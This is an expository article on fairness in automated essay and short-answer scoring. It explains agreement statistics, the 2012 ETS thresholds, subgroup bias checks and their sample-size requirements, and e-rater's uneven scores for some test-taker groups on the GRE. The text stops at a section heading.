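# Fairness Requirements for Automated Scoring in Educational Assessment: Why Coding Accuracy Alone Does Not Justify Use

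## How machines score answers, and what makes a score fair

Automated scoring is the use of computers to score answers that test takers produce themselves, such as essays, short written explanations, recorded speech or messages typed to teammates. Testing specialists call these constructed responses. Multiple-choice questions can be scored with an answer key, but scoring an essay requires judgement, and for most of the history of testing a person provided it. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2020), a short course for testing specialists, describes automated scoring as the work of algorithms that mimic human scorers and attributes its growing use to speed and cost.

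Computers help score the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, and the TOEFL, a test of English for people who want to study abroad. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) point out in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* that an unfair score on such a test can deprive someone of a place or a career. The usual argument for automated scoring is that computers agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with one another. The strength of this argument depends on where the human ratings come from and on what one means by a fair score.

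### From an answer to a reported score

Every test is meant to measure a construct, which is some knowledge or skill such as reading comprehension or logical reasoning. For constructed responses, a rubric links the answer to the construct by describing in writing what an answer must do to earn each score point. Nesbitt and Quesen, in *Machines Imitating Humans*, describe how a large testing programme applies a rubric. Staff first score a set of sample papers with particular care, covering every score point. They use some of these papers to train the other raters and mix others, called validity papers, in with the live papers so that supervisors can monitor the scoring. A second person scores at least some of the papers, and the programme compares the two results.

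To automate scoring, the programme splits the papers that people have scored into two sets, one for building a scoring model and one for testing it. Most models need hundreds or thousands of scored papers. Once the model scores the test set as well as people do, it can score alongside them or replace them. Most programmes still send a paper to a person when the model's confidence in its score is low.

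The oldest kind of scoring model, which goes back to the 1960s, uses language features that specialists design by hand. Software measures each feature in the answer, for instance its length or the quality of its grammar, and a regression combines the measurements into a predicted score:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the features, and the computer picks the weights b₀ to bₖ that bring the predictions as close as possible to the human scores in the training set. One advantage is that an expert can check whether each feature belongs to the construct. Madnani and colleagues caution that such a review may miss problems, because many features depend on complicated sentence-parsing software and some qualities of speech and writing can only be measured indirectly.

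Fine-tuning removes the need for hand-made features. Developers take a language model, a neural network already trained to predict words in a very large body of text, and train it further on answers paired with human scores until it gives the score directly. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, note that fine-tuned models often match human judgements better than earlier machine-learning methods do. People still have to produce the training set. In work on chat messages, they often have to label 10 to 25 per cent of the data before the computer can label the rest.

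The newest approach leaves out even that step. The developer gives a general language model the rubric in plain words, perhaps with a few examples, and asks it to judge each answer. This makes it easy to try several rubrics on the same answers, but results vary a good deal with the task. Hao and colleagues report good performance on simple jobs, such as labelling the sentiment of a text, and weaker performance on complex discourse. They recommend checking each combination of task and model separately, which still requires some answers that people have judged.

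A computer may assign a code, which is a category label, instead of a score. Hao and colleagues' scheme, for example, places each chat message from teams of four in a category such as "eliciting information" or "sharing information". These codes have no order, so to turn them into a score, somebody has to decide what to count and how to combine the counts for people who may have sent very different numbers of messages. An item score is a number for one whole answer, such as 4 out of 6 for an essay. The reported score, which appears on the certificate, usually combines many items. Test makers also adjust it for differences in difficulty between versions of the test, a procedure called equating. Machines assign codes or item scores, but schools and universities act on reported scores, where an error that looks small on one essay may have cancelled out or built up.

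### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of human–machine agreement is the percentage of answers on which the two coincide. It flatters a machine whenever one category is very common, because two raters who paid no attention to the answers would still coincide often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ the share to expect by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

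A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that a person and a machine both mark the same 100 short answers as right or wrong:

| | Machine: right | Machine: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human: right | 70 | 10 |
| Human: wrong | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 answers, so pₒ = 0.80. Each marks 80 answers right. Two raters marking at random in those proportions would both mark an answer right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both mark it wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so pₑ = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.80.

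In another batch of 100 answers, the human and the machine agree that 40 are right and 40 are wrong, with the same 20 disagreements as before. Agreement is again 80 percent, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.60. If the two batches came from different groups of test takers, the kappas would differ widely even though the machine disagreed with the human equally often in each group. Anyone who compares kappas between groups therefore also has to look at how the scores are distributed.

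For ordered scores it makes sense to treat a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 1 and 6. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, does this by squaring the distance:

QWK = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that the human scored i and the machine scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each score. A gap of one point counts 1, two points 4, and three points 9. A machine that is often off by one point can therefore have a high QWK, as long as the scores are spread over a wide range.

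Kappa and QWK both leave open whether the machine is harsher or more lenient than the people. For that there is the standardized mean difference, or SMD:

SMD = (mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation of the scores

A positive value means the machine gives the higher scores. Nesbitt and Quesen give ±0.10 as an example of a limit beyond which a programme might flag a problem, and they insist on computing the value separately for each group of students.

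For example, imagine 1,000 essays with a standard deviation of one point. For the 900 essays from group A, the machine's average is 0.02 above the human average. For the 100 essays from group B, it is 0.18 below. The overall difference is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.18, which is zero, and such a small shift in a tenth of the essays would hardly change the overall QWK. Yet switching to the machine lowers group B's average score by almost a fifth of a standard deviation. A random sample may also contain too few papers from small groups to measure anything, so Nesbitt and Quesen advise programmes to oversample them.

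### Human ratings as the yardstick

Developers compare machine scores with human scores because an essay has no answer key. The rubric is written for human readers, and without a machine, the test would report the human score. Researchers therefore use "accuracy" to mean a machine's agreement with a human rating. The ideal standard would be the human true score, the average an answer would get from a great many raters. In practice, each answer gets one or two ratings, and each rating contains some error.

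Madnani and colleagues collect research on the sources of error in human scoring. Raters get tired, novices score differently from experienced raters, and a rater's language background can affect how they judge someone else's language. Different people sometimes give the same answer different scores, which is why high-stakes tests often use more than one rating. A computer has an advantage here because it does not tire and can give the same answer the same score every time.

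That kind of consistency does not help if the machine has copied a mistake. One can think of a human rating as the sum of what the answer deserves under the rubric, a systematic bias, and a random error. A model trained on thousands of ratings will largely average out the random errors, which go in both directions, but not the bias, which goes in one. If raters tend to take 0.3 points off essays with certain features of a dialect, a model that does the same will match the human scores more closely, so the fitting procedure will favour it. The human scores in the test set have the same bias, so comparing them with the machine's scores shows no problem for the dialect's speakers or anyone else. Nesbitt and Quesen concede that the group-by-group evaluation they recommend cannot work if the raters behind the training data are biased. Nesbitt and other colleagues have looked for such bias directly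 by building an index of African American English features in student writing from a large test, to see whether students who used those features lost points for it. Relating a student's language to the score statistically requires an index of this kind.

Machines can add faults of their own. A group with few answers in the training data may get poor predictions even if its human scores were sound. A feature may also predict human scores without deserving much weight. Better writers tend to write longer essays, so length correlates with the human score, but length does not make an essay good. RSMTool, the free software that Madnani and colleagues present, therefore computes how strongly each feature relates to the human score after removing the effect of length. It can also compare the average value of a feature between groups of test takers who received the same score. In a demonstration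 on real essays with invented labels for the writers' native languages, a grammar feature was lower on average for the "Hindi" group at every score level, which in real data would call for an investigation. This comparison is useful for finding features that work differently across groups, but it relies on human scores, which already contain any bias the raters share.

A language model that scores from a rubric alone is not trained on the test's human scores, so it cannot pick up their bias in this way. It has other sources of bias, including the internet text used to train it. Hao and colleagues note that this text represents demographic groups unevenly and may tilt models toward dominant norms in dialect, conversational style or the ways men and women talk. Developers also check these models against human ratings. If the raters are biased against a group, a model without that bias would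 disagree with them more for that group than for others, and would look worse on a group-by-group check.

### What the professional standards mean by fairness

The main professional reference for testing in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published it together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*, and the 2014 edition has been free to read since 2021. That edition's fairness chapter merged three chapters from the 1999 edition and was the most heavily revised chapter, according to Buros' *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*.

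The 2014 edition of the *Standards* ties fairness to validity. ETS, the organisation behind the GRE and the TOEFL, bases its guidelines for test developers on a phrase from that edition: "fairness is a fundamental validity issue". The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999) describes validity as concerning what a test measures and what meaning one can draw from the results. Fairness then requires that the meaning hold for everyone. Hao and colleagues summarise the 2014 definition as scores with equivalent meaning, interpretation and intended use across groups of test takers. If a university takes a certain English score as a sign that an applicant can follow lectures, the score must be as good a sign for applicants from Cairo as for applicants from Lima.

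The *Standards* are being revised, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) names the people in charge. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, found that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI and automation, among other things. In June 2026 the draft was on track for public comment in early fall, according to NCME's *President's Message* (2026). No new edition had appeared by early December 2026, and the 2014 definition still stands.

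That definition does not require groups to have equal average scores. As the Center for Assessment's *Fairness in Educational Testing* puts it, there would be no reason to give a test if every student had to get the same result. Madnani and colleagues expect some differences between groups because societies distribute money and schooling unequally. They add that differences large enough to matter in practice should be investigated to find out whether something other than the construct caused them.

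Score differences caused by something the test is not meant to measure are called construct-irrelevant variance. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* uses a standard example, a mathematics test in difficult English, which creates a barrier for some students that has nothing to do with mathematics. Madnani and colleagues cite research in which the screen resolution of the monitors may have affected scores on some tests. They also mention that people whose native language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage on a test of English, which they regard as legitimate because reading English is part of what the test measures. The same advantage on a mathematics test would be a flaw. The size of a gap therefore does not show whether it is fair. Equal averages do not show that scores are fair either, since a group that knows more but loses points for irrelevant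 reasons can have the same average as a group that knows less.

### Two properties with one name

Research on automated scoring often uses "fairness" narrowly, to mean that machine scores are consistent across subgroups. Hao and colleagues point out that this differs from fairness in the sense of the *Standards*. Subgroup consistency means that a machine matches human raters equally well in every group and does not score any group higher or lower than they do. Score fairness means that test scores have the same meaning, and support the same uses, for every group. The two are easy to confuse. Madnani and colleagues, for example, define fairness as the absence of systematic bias from construct-irrelevant factors, which is close to the *Standards*, but a main part of their software tests whether agreement with human scores is the same across groups.

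A machine can have the narrower property while the test lacks the wider one. One reason is the bias that raters and machine share, described above. Another is that scoring is only one of the four stages at which Madnani and colleagues say a test can go wrong. The others are writing the questions, the conditions under which people take the test, and interpreting the results. Comparing human and machine scores checks only the scoring and takes the answers as given. If an essay question assumes familiarity with a sport that some test takers have never watched, their essays may be weak, and the human and the machine will both give them low scores.

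A computer might code every group's chat messages exactly as trained people do. Even then, the number of messages labelled as negotiation might not measure negotiating skill equally well for people who are used to bargaining openly and people who have learned to bargain through hints.

The thesis to test therefore has two parts. Good overall agreement between a machine and human raters does not establish subgroup consistency, and subgroup consistency does not establish score fairness. The invented numbers for groups A and B and the invented dialect penalty show only that such failures are possible. Measuring how often they occur in working tests, and how large they are, requires data from those tests.

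## The 2012 ETS framework: agreement thresholds and subgroup checks

Many testing programmes take their thresholds for how closely a machine must agree with human raters from one article. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets out guidelines for high-stakes tests in which a computer scores alongside people. Large testing programmes still relied heavily on these guidelines more than ten years later, according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023).

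Agreement with human scores is only one of five kinds of evidence that Williamson and colleagues ask for. A testing programme should first check whether the software suits the purpose of the test. A system that mainly measures grammar and vocabulary may suit a test of basic English but not a test of argument. Machine scores should match human scores, relate sensibly to independent measures, and generalise across tasks and versions of the test. Finally, the programme should examine how switching to machine scoring affects test takers as a whole and groups among them.

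### Where the thresholds come from

For agreement, the guidelines come with numbers:

| Comparison | Requirement |
|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between machine and human scores | at least 0.70 |
| Loss compared with the agreement between two humans | under 0.10 |
| SMD for all test takers, in either direction | under 0.15 |
| SMD within each subgroup, in either direction | under 0.10 |

The 0.70 threshold is based on the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. Because 0.70 squared is 0.49, roughly half of the variance at the threshold belongs to the scoring model and the rest is error, as Casabianca and colleagues explain. The choice of half is a convention. The kind of error also matters, because random noise largely cancels over several tasks, while error that follows test takers' language background does not.

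*Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, the ETS scoring manual by McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2022), gives another reason for the 0.70 threshold. Programmes often require a reliability of 0.70 from human raters, so the threshold holds the machine to the same standard. The manual also reports that ETS and other organisations have used these or similar criteria productively. That experience is some evidence for the criteria, but a programme that mainly monitors its overall figures could miss a problem in a small group for years.

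A fixed threshold takes no account of how good the human ratings are. If M is the machine's score, H a single human rating and T the human true score, then

cor(M, H) = cor(M, T) × √(reliability of H)

where the reliability is the correlation between two human raters. With a reliability of 0.50, a machine that predicts every true score perfectly has a correlation of only 0.71 with a rater and barely passes. With a reliability of 0.90, a machine can pass while leaving about 46 per cent of the variance in true scores unexplained. Uto (2026) therefore derives separate ceilings for each set of essays, which need nothing more than two ratings per essay. One is the highest QWK that a perfect predictor of true scores could reach. The other is the QWK of a machine that makes as much error as one human rater, a practical target if the machine is to replace that rater.

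The limit on the loss against human–human agreement partly makes up for this weakness. If two people reach 0.90, a machine at 0.70 fails. But the two rules can point in opposite directions, as they do in a case study in the ETS manual, a social studies test with five short-answer prompts:

| Prompt | Human–human QWK | Human–machine QWK | Overall SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.148 |
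| 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.109 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.013 |

On prompts 2, 3 and 4, the machine agreed with a human rater better than a second human did, but its QWK was still below 0.70. If the human–human QWK is taken as the reliability, even a perfect machine could reach a correlation of only about 0.73 on prompt 4. These prompts also had only two or three score points, and ETS notes that QWK tends to be lower on short scales. Prompt 1 clearly fails on agreement, but its SMD is below the limit of 0.15.

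Other programmes have set different thresholds. *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement* (Johnson and McCaffrey, 2023) cites the rules for PARCC, a school test shared by several American states, which required a correlation of 0.70, a QWK of only 0.40 and exact agreement on at least 65 per cent of answers. ETS now writes that no threshold suits every test, and that thresholds should prompt a closer look rather than determine the decision.

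The SMD limits also reflect a judgement about what counts as small, and that judgement depends on how many machine scores go into a result. Suppose a test has ten essays, scores on any two of them correlate at 0.5, and the machine underscores a group by 0.09 standard deviations on each. Every essay passes the subgroup limit. But the shifts add up faster than the spread of total scores grows, so the group's total score is 0.12 standard deviations too low, which fails. Programmes should therefore check total scores as well as single answers, as ETS recommends.

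### Four checks on subgroups

Williamson and colleagues proposed four comparisons between groups, which Johnson and McCaffrey list. The best known is the SMD within each group.

A programme should also compare how closely human and machine scores correlate within each group. A machine's scores can be right on average for a group but erratic within it, with strong writers scored too low and weak writers too high. The SMD would then be zero, even though the group's best applicants lose places at a selective university.

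The remaining two comparisons concern the test scores. One is their reliability in each group, meaning how consistently the test would rank the same people if they took it again. The other is how well machine scores predict an outside criterion, such as later grades, in each group. Of the four comparisons, this one is the most likely to expose a bias that raters and machine share, because it doesn't rely on ratings of the same answers, although grades can be biased too.

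Only the SMD has a numerical limit, and Johnson and McCaffrey call it the one direct test for bias among the four. In their experience it is also the check that programmes use most. A recent competition to score answers from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of what American pupils know, required no other fairness check. (Codes without an order have no mean, so researchers who code team chat have to adapt the check to categories.)

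Even this check leaves room for choice, because the SMD changes with the standard deviation in the denominator. Williamson and colleagues suggested pooling the human and machine standard deviations within the group:

SMD for group g = (mean machine score − mean human score) / √((s²ₕ + s²ₘ) / 2)

Here sₕ and sₘ are the standard deviations of the group's human and machine scores. ETS describes a version that uses the standard deviations of the entire sample instead. Suppose the machine scores a group 0.08 points lower on average than human raters do, and the standard deviation is 0.7 for the group and 1 for the whole sample. The SMD is −0.08 with the sample's standard deviation, which passes, but −0.11 with the group's, which fails. A programme should therefore choose the formula before seeing the results.

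### How overall figures hide a small group

Suppose that a machine is exactly as lenient as human raters towards 95 per cent of test takers and underscores the other 5 per cent by 0.40 standard deviations. The overall SMD is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−0.40) = −0.02

The limit for all test takers is 0.15, so the machine passes easily. But within the small group, the SMD is four times the subgroup limit of 0.10. This error barely changes the overall SMD because the group is small, not because an opposite error cancels it, as happened with groups A and B. For the overall SMD to reach 0.15, the machine would have to underscore the group by three standard deviations. On a six-point essay scale with a standard deviation of one point, that would turn a 5 into a 2.

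The error hardly changes QWK either. If human and machine scores correlate at 0.80, have equal variances and otherwise behave alike in both groups, overall QWK falls from 0.800 to about 0.797. The effect on the people concerned is large, however. If the shift carries over to the reported score, scores are normally distributed and the pass mark is the group's average, half the group would pass with human scoring and about 34 per cent with the machine.

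### Measuring error against the true score

QWK and the correlation compare the machine with single human ratings, errors included. ETS researchers have proposed an alternative, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE. It starts from the crudest possible prediction, which gives every answer the average score. The mean squared error of that prediction is the variance of the true scores, and PRMSE is the share of it that the machine removes:

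PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / var(T)

E stands for the average over all answers. PRMSE is 1 for a perfect machine and 0 for one that does no better than the crude prediction.

The true score T can't be observed, but two human ratings per answer are enough to estimate PRMSE if rating errors are random. The variance of T equals the variance of the ratings times the correlation between two raters, and the remaining variance is rating error. The machine's mean squared error against T equals its mean squared difference from a human rating minus the variance of the rating errors. For example, if ratings have a variance of 1 and two raters correlate at 0.80, the true scores have a variance of 0.80 and the rating errors a variance of 0.20. If the mean squared difference between machine scores and human ratings is 0.36, the machine's mean squared error against T is 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16, and PRMSE is 1 −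 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.80.

Casabianca and colleagues split PRMSE into three parts:

PRMSE = ρ² − δ² − ρ²(1 − γ)²

- ρ is the correlation between machine scores and true scores.
- δ is the mean shift, the machine's mean minus the mean true score, divided by the standard deviation of the true scores.
- γ describes the scale. It is the standard deviation of the machine scores divided by ρ times the standard deviation of the true scores, and it equals 1 when the spread of the machine scores is best for prediction.

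A programme can correct the mean and spread of machine scores afterwards by rescaling them and adding a constant, but improving the correlation requires better features, better training data or a better model. In the social studies case, PRMSE, which adjusts for noise in the human ratings, was 0.28, 0.68, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.82 for the five prompts. The result confirms the failure on prompt 1, while prompts 2 and 3 come close to 0.70 after the adjustment.

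Casabianca and colleagues examined how much PRMSE matters for reported scores, using a test that helps schools decide which pupils need support with English. The test had 26 reading items with fixed answer options and six writing tasks, and 11,532 pupils had taken it. On one writing task, a description of a picture, the machine had a PRMSE of 0.986. The researchers then deliberately made its scores worse by adding noise, moving the mean or changing the scale, and recalculated every pupil's overall score for written language after each change.

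Noise distorted the results most. When it lowered PRMSE to 0.46, the typical difference from results based on human ratings rose from 2.5 to 6.7 points on the full test. On a shortened test of 16 items, the difference rose from 7.9 to 16.7 points, more than a fifth of a standard deviation, and one pupil in ten was placed in a different performance level.

Moving the mean by more than half a standard deviation lowered PRMSE to 0.66 but left QWK at 0.78, well above the old threshold. On the short test, the share of pupils in the lowest of the four levels fell from 37 to 30 per cent. If a test decides who gets language support, lenient machine scoring can therefore also do harm, because pupils may lose help they need. A change of scale produced a similar PRMSE of 0.68, but almost 99 per cent of pupils kept their level, so PRMSE alone does not show how many pupils a faulty machine will affect.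 The experiment altered only one item on one test, and faulty scoring of several items could do more harm.

In the same study, Casabianca and colleagues mention an item with an excellent QWK (0.86) and SMD (0.01) but a PRMSE of only 0.25. They take this as a warning that thresholds for one statistic may not carry over to another. However, this combination is mathematically impossible for a single set of scores. With equal means, a QWK of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43, and of at least 0.72 if human and machine scores also have the same spread. The conflict probably comes from how the statistics were calculated, for instance from different samples of answers, or from rounded scores for one and unrounded scores for the other. The example is still a good reason to report more than one statistic and to say which scores were used for each.

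The study suggests a minimum PRMSE of 0.70 unless other evidence supports the scores. Above roughly 0.95, ETS considers machine and human scores interchangeable for most purposes. Between these values, programmes have to weigh how much their case for the scores depends on agreement with human raters, how they use the machine's scores and how much harm an error could do. For the social studies test, ETS set a threshold of 0.80 for ρ² alone because the scale of the scores did not matter, and only prompt 5 met it.

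ETS adds that a PRMSE above 0.95 leaves little room for bias between groups. This is true for large groups but a weak guarantee for small ones, because PRMSE is an average over all test takers. At a PRMSE of 0.95, the remaining error equals 5 per cent of the true-score variance. In the extreme case where all of it falls on 5 per cent of test takers, the machine could score them a full standard deviation too low. The shift of 0.40 in the masking example lowers PRMSE by only about 0.01. Computing PRMSE separately for each group requires double ratings in every group. In the English test, 568 pupils had two human ratings for their writing, so a group making up 5 per cent of them would have had about 28.

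### Comparing people with the same true score

The SMD within a group can also raise a false alarm. To keep squared errors small, a regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. Suppose ρ² is 0.75 and a group's mean true score is 0.5 standard deviations above the general mean. By the formula in Johnson and McCaffrey, the group's average machine score is then only 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 above it. The machine underscores the group by 0.125 standard deviations of the true score, which exceeds the limit if raters are reasonably reliable. The alarm is false because people with the same true score get the same machine score on average, whatever their group.

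Whether this is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Under separation, people with the same true score should have the same distribution of machine scores in every group. This matters to a test taker who wants the same treatment as an equally good writer. Under sufficiency, people with the same machine score should have the same distribution of true scores in every group, which matters to someone comparing two applicants who both scored 4. Johnson and McCaffrey consider both definitions reasonable but base their tests on separation because it matches how testing specialists already look for differential item functioning. Like the *Standards*, they do not require equal scores across groups.

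The conflict between separation and an SMD of zero mattered less in 2012, when ETS scored essays with linear regression and often rescaled the results to match the mean and spread of the human scores. The two go together for such a model if it tracks true scores as closely as a single human rater does, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network.

Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, brought methods from psychological measurement to this problem. Johnson and McCaffrey explain two tests of this kind. One is a regression:

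M = β₀ + β₁T + β_g + error

The term β_g is the bonus or penalty that answers from group g receive compared with equally good answers from a reference group. Under separation, it is zero for every group.

T cannot be observed directly. The conditional score difference, used in research on spoken English tests, instead compares people with the same human rating, but errors in the ratings can make this comparison show a bias that does not exist. Suppose two groups' true averages lie 0.5 points apart and the ratings have a reliability of 0.80 within each group. Among people with the same rating, those from the stronger group still have true scores 0.10 points higher on average, because the rating is more likely to understate their true score. A machine that scored everyone perfectly would therefore give them higher scores and appear to favour them. To avoid this, Johnson and McCaffrey use errors-in-variables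 regression, which estimates the size of the rating errors from double-rated answers and removes their effect from the calculation.

Their other test is a structural equation model, which treats the true score as a hidden variable behind both the human ratings and the machine's score:

M = γ_g + λ_gT + error

In this equation, γ_g is the starting level for group g, and λ_g is the slope, the number of points the machine awards for each additional point of true score. (This γ is unrelated to the γ in PRMSE.) The test compares a model in which each group has its own starting level, slope and error variance with a model in which all groups share them. Because the test includes error variance, it can also detect a machine whose scores are right on average for a group but less precise than for other groups.

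Johnson and McCaffrey tried both tests on three reading questions for middle-school pupils in the United States, with between 16,200 and 18,500 answers each. For the demonstration, they built a simple scoring model whose only input was which pairs of letters occurred in an answer. Its QWK was 0.83, 0.77 and 0.71, so it met the 0.70 threshold on all three questions. On the first two, the largest gap between any two ethnic groups with equal true scores was under 0.10 standard deviations. The differences were still statistically significant in the structural equation test, because very large samples make even trivial differences significant.

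The third question asked pupils which of two positions was more persuasive. Compared with human scoring, the machine favoured Asian pupils by 0.16 standard deviations and disadvantaged American Indian and Alaska Native pupils by 0.17, a gap of almost a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. It also disadvantaged Black pupils by 0.12. The old rules would have revealed part of the problem, since the machine's correlation with human scores was 0.14 lower than the correlation between two humans. But the second question had a drop in correlation of 0.12 with very little group bias, so the size of the drop was a poor guide to the bias.

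The researchers then looked for the cause. Of the five letter pairs that most favoured Asian pupils, four came from words in the question, such as "persuasive". Asian pupils repeated these words more often, which raised their machine scores. They also used a wider variety of letter pairs, about 127 on average compared with 82 for American Indian and Alaska Native pupils, and greater variety tended to raise the machine score. Experts would have to judge whether repeating words from the question is part of a good answer or irrelevant to it.

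Johnson and McCaffrey also retrained the machine with a penalty for group differences. This removed much of the bias and reduced PRMSE from 0.62 to about 0.60. They suggest that the best decision might be not to use the machine for this question, since both values are low.

Both tests rely on the human ratings being fair, so neither can detect a bias that all raters share. In another chapter of the same book, Lane calls for sound evidence that human scoring is valid and fair before anyone designs a scoring engine.

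### How many people a subgroup check needs

Any check on a group depends on how many of its members are in the sample. Let human and machine scores have the same variance and correlate at r. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)), measured in standard deviations of the scores. For r = 0.8 this is 0.63. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the group's SMD is the observed value plus or minus

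1.96 × 0.63 / √n

where n is the number of people in the group. To bring this down to ±0.10, a programme needs about 150 people. If the group makes up 5 per cent of test takers, a random sample would have to contain about 3,000 answers, which is why oversampling small groups is so useful.

Even 150 people are enough only if the observed SMD is exactly zero. The interval then just fits between −0.10 and +0.10, and the programme can say with some confidence that the true value is within the limit. If the observed SMD is 0.05, the same conclusion requires about 600 people. A programme needs a little over 300 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true shift of 0.10 as statistically significant.

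Research on language models falls far short of these numbers. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (Alghamdi and Alghizzi, 2026) reviewed 52 studies from 2022 to 2025 in which language models scored or commented on second-language learners' work. Forty-two studies compared the models' output with human scores. Nine analyzed subgroups, with a median of 34 people per group.

With 34 people and a correlation of 0.8, the interval around the SMD is ±0.21, and a study of that size has about a 15 per cent chance of detecting a true shift of 0.10. Flagging every group with an observed SMD above 0.10 does not help, because more than a third of groups with no true shift would be flagged by chance. The correlation check is also imprecise, since an observed correlation of 0.80 in a group of 34 is compatible with true values from 0.63 to 0.90. Agreement may be weaker than 0.8. The average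 correlation was 0.66 in the three studies whose correlations Alghamdi and Alghizzi could verify and combine, and at that level an SMD interval of ±0.10 requires about 260 people.

Four of the nine studies looked for bias in the scores themselves. Two found no significant differences between groups, and two found that the models scored lower-proficiency learners more harshly or more leniently than others, especially on text organisation. Alghamdi and Alghizzi caution against reading the non-significant results as evidence of fairness. One study reported statistical power below 0.40 for several such results, so it would have missed a real difference more often than not. None of the nine compared speakers of different dialects, or learners who had grown up with the language at home with those who had not.

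Programmes also have to decide how to treat small groups. In the social studies case, two of the SMDs for ethnic groups exceeded 0.10. ETS accepted a value of 0.12 because the group was small and a review of the question found no fairness problem. It rejected prompt 1, which had a value of 0.145, a large group and troublesome wording. The review is a sensible reason for accepting the value, but the group's size is a weaker one. A small group makes the estimate less certain, so the true shift could be close to zero or well above 0.12, and any shift affects each member as much as it would in a large group.

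*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) presents a newer test that is robust to small samples and uses loss functions, which assign a penalty to each kind of wrong decision. In general, empirical Bayesian methods use the results for all groups to estimate how much the true shifts vary between groups, and then pull each group's result towards the others, more strongly when the group has less data.

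For instance, a group of 34 people might have an observed SMD of −0.25. If shifts in other groups typically vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, most of the −0.25 is probably chance, and the estimate shrinks to about −0.04. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the estimate shrinks only to −0.16. Whether to investigate then depends on how serious each kind of error is. If a programme considers missing a biased score four times as bad as investigating a fair one, it should investigate whenever the probability of bias is above one in five.

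Borrowing information in this way reduces false alarms, but it can hide poor scoring of a small group like the one in the masking example. If the machine scores nearly every other group well, their results pull the estimate for the small group towards zero. Collecting more answers from that group's members avoids this.

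## The e-rater essay scorer on the GRE and TOEFL

ETS's essay-scoring program, e-rater, had excellent overall results when ETS was preparing to use it on the GRE. Test takers then wrote two essays, an "issue" essay arguing for a view on a general question and an "argument" essay examining someone else's reasoning. Human raters scored both on a six-point scale. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, tested e-rater on essays from 2006 and 2007. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, report the results, which cover more than 750,000 essays. On both tasks, the average machine score was within 0.02 standard deviations of the average human score. On issue essays, e-rater agreed with a human rater more closely than a second human did.

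For some groups, however, e-rater's scores differed from human scores by more than ETS's limit of 0.10 standard deviations. For test takers in China, e-rater's scores on issue essays were as much as 0.60 standard deviations above the human scores. For African American test takers, its scores on argument essays were as much as 0.18 below.

### How e-rater turns text into a score

E-rater is a regression on hand-made features, the oldest kind of scoring model. The version that Wendler and Bridgeman describe has eleven features. Four cover more than 30 types of error in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Three measure average word length, vocabulary sophistication, and how well the writer handles prepositions and common word combinations. "Organisation" is the number of functional parts in the essay, such as a thesis or a supporting point, and "development" is the average length of those parts.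 The last two features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of strong and weak essays on the same question.

The number of parts multiplied by their average length is roughly the length of the essay, so a writer who adds text raises organisation, development or both, even though none of these features is called length.

A "generic" version of e-rater leaves out the two features for topic vocabulary, which lets ETS use one model for every question. Leaving them out barely reduces agreement with human raters. On GRE issue essays, the generic scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.79, compared with 0.80 for a model that included topic vocabulary and 0.74 for a second human. The ETS researchers concluded that human raters gave content little weight. Another possibility is that people with good ideas usually also write well, so measures of form can also indicate the quality of the content.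 They fail to do so when a writer has memorised polished paragraphs that would suit any question.

ETS saw early on how much e-rater's agreement with human readers depends on the essays being scored. It invited 27 people, among them linguists and testing specialists, to write essays that would fool e-rater. Two human readers' scores for the resulting 63 essays correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with either reader's at only about 0.40. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes one text that repeated several paragraphs 37 times. E-rater gave it the highest score and the human raters gave it the lowest. ETS has since added filters that send such repetitive essays to human raters. Few test takers try to fool a machine, but form can also be a poor guide to content in essays by a group that has learned to write in an unusual way.

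### Close agreement for most groups, but not for China

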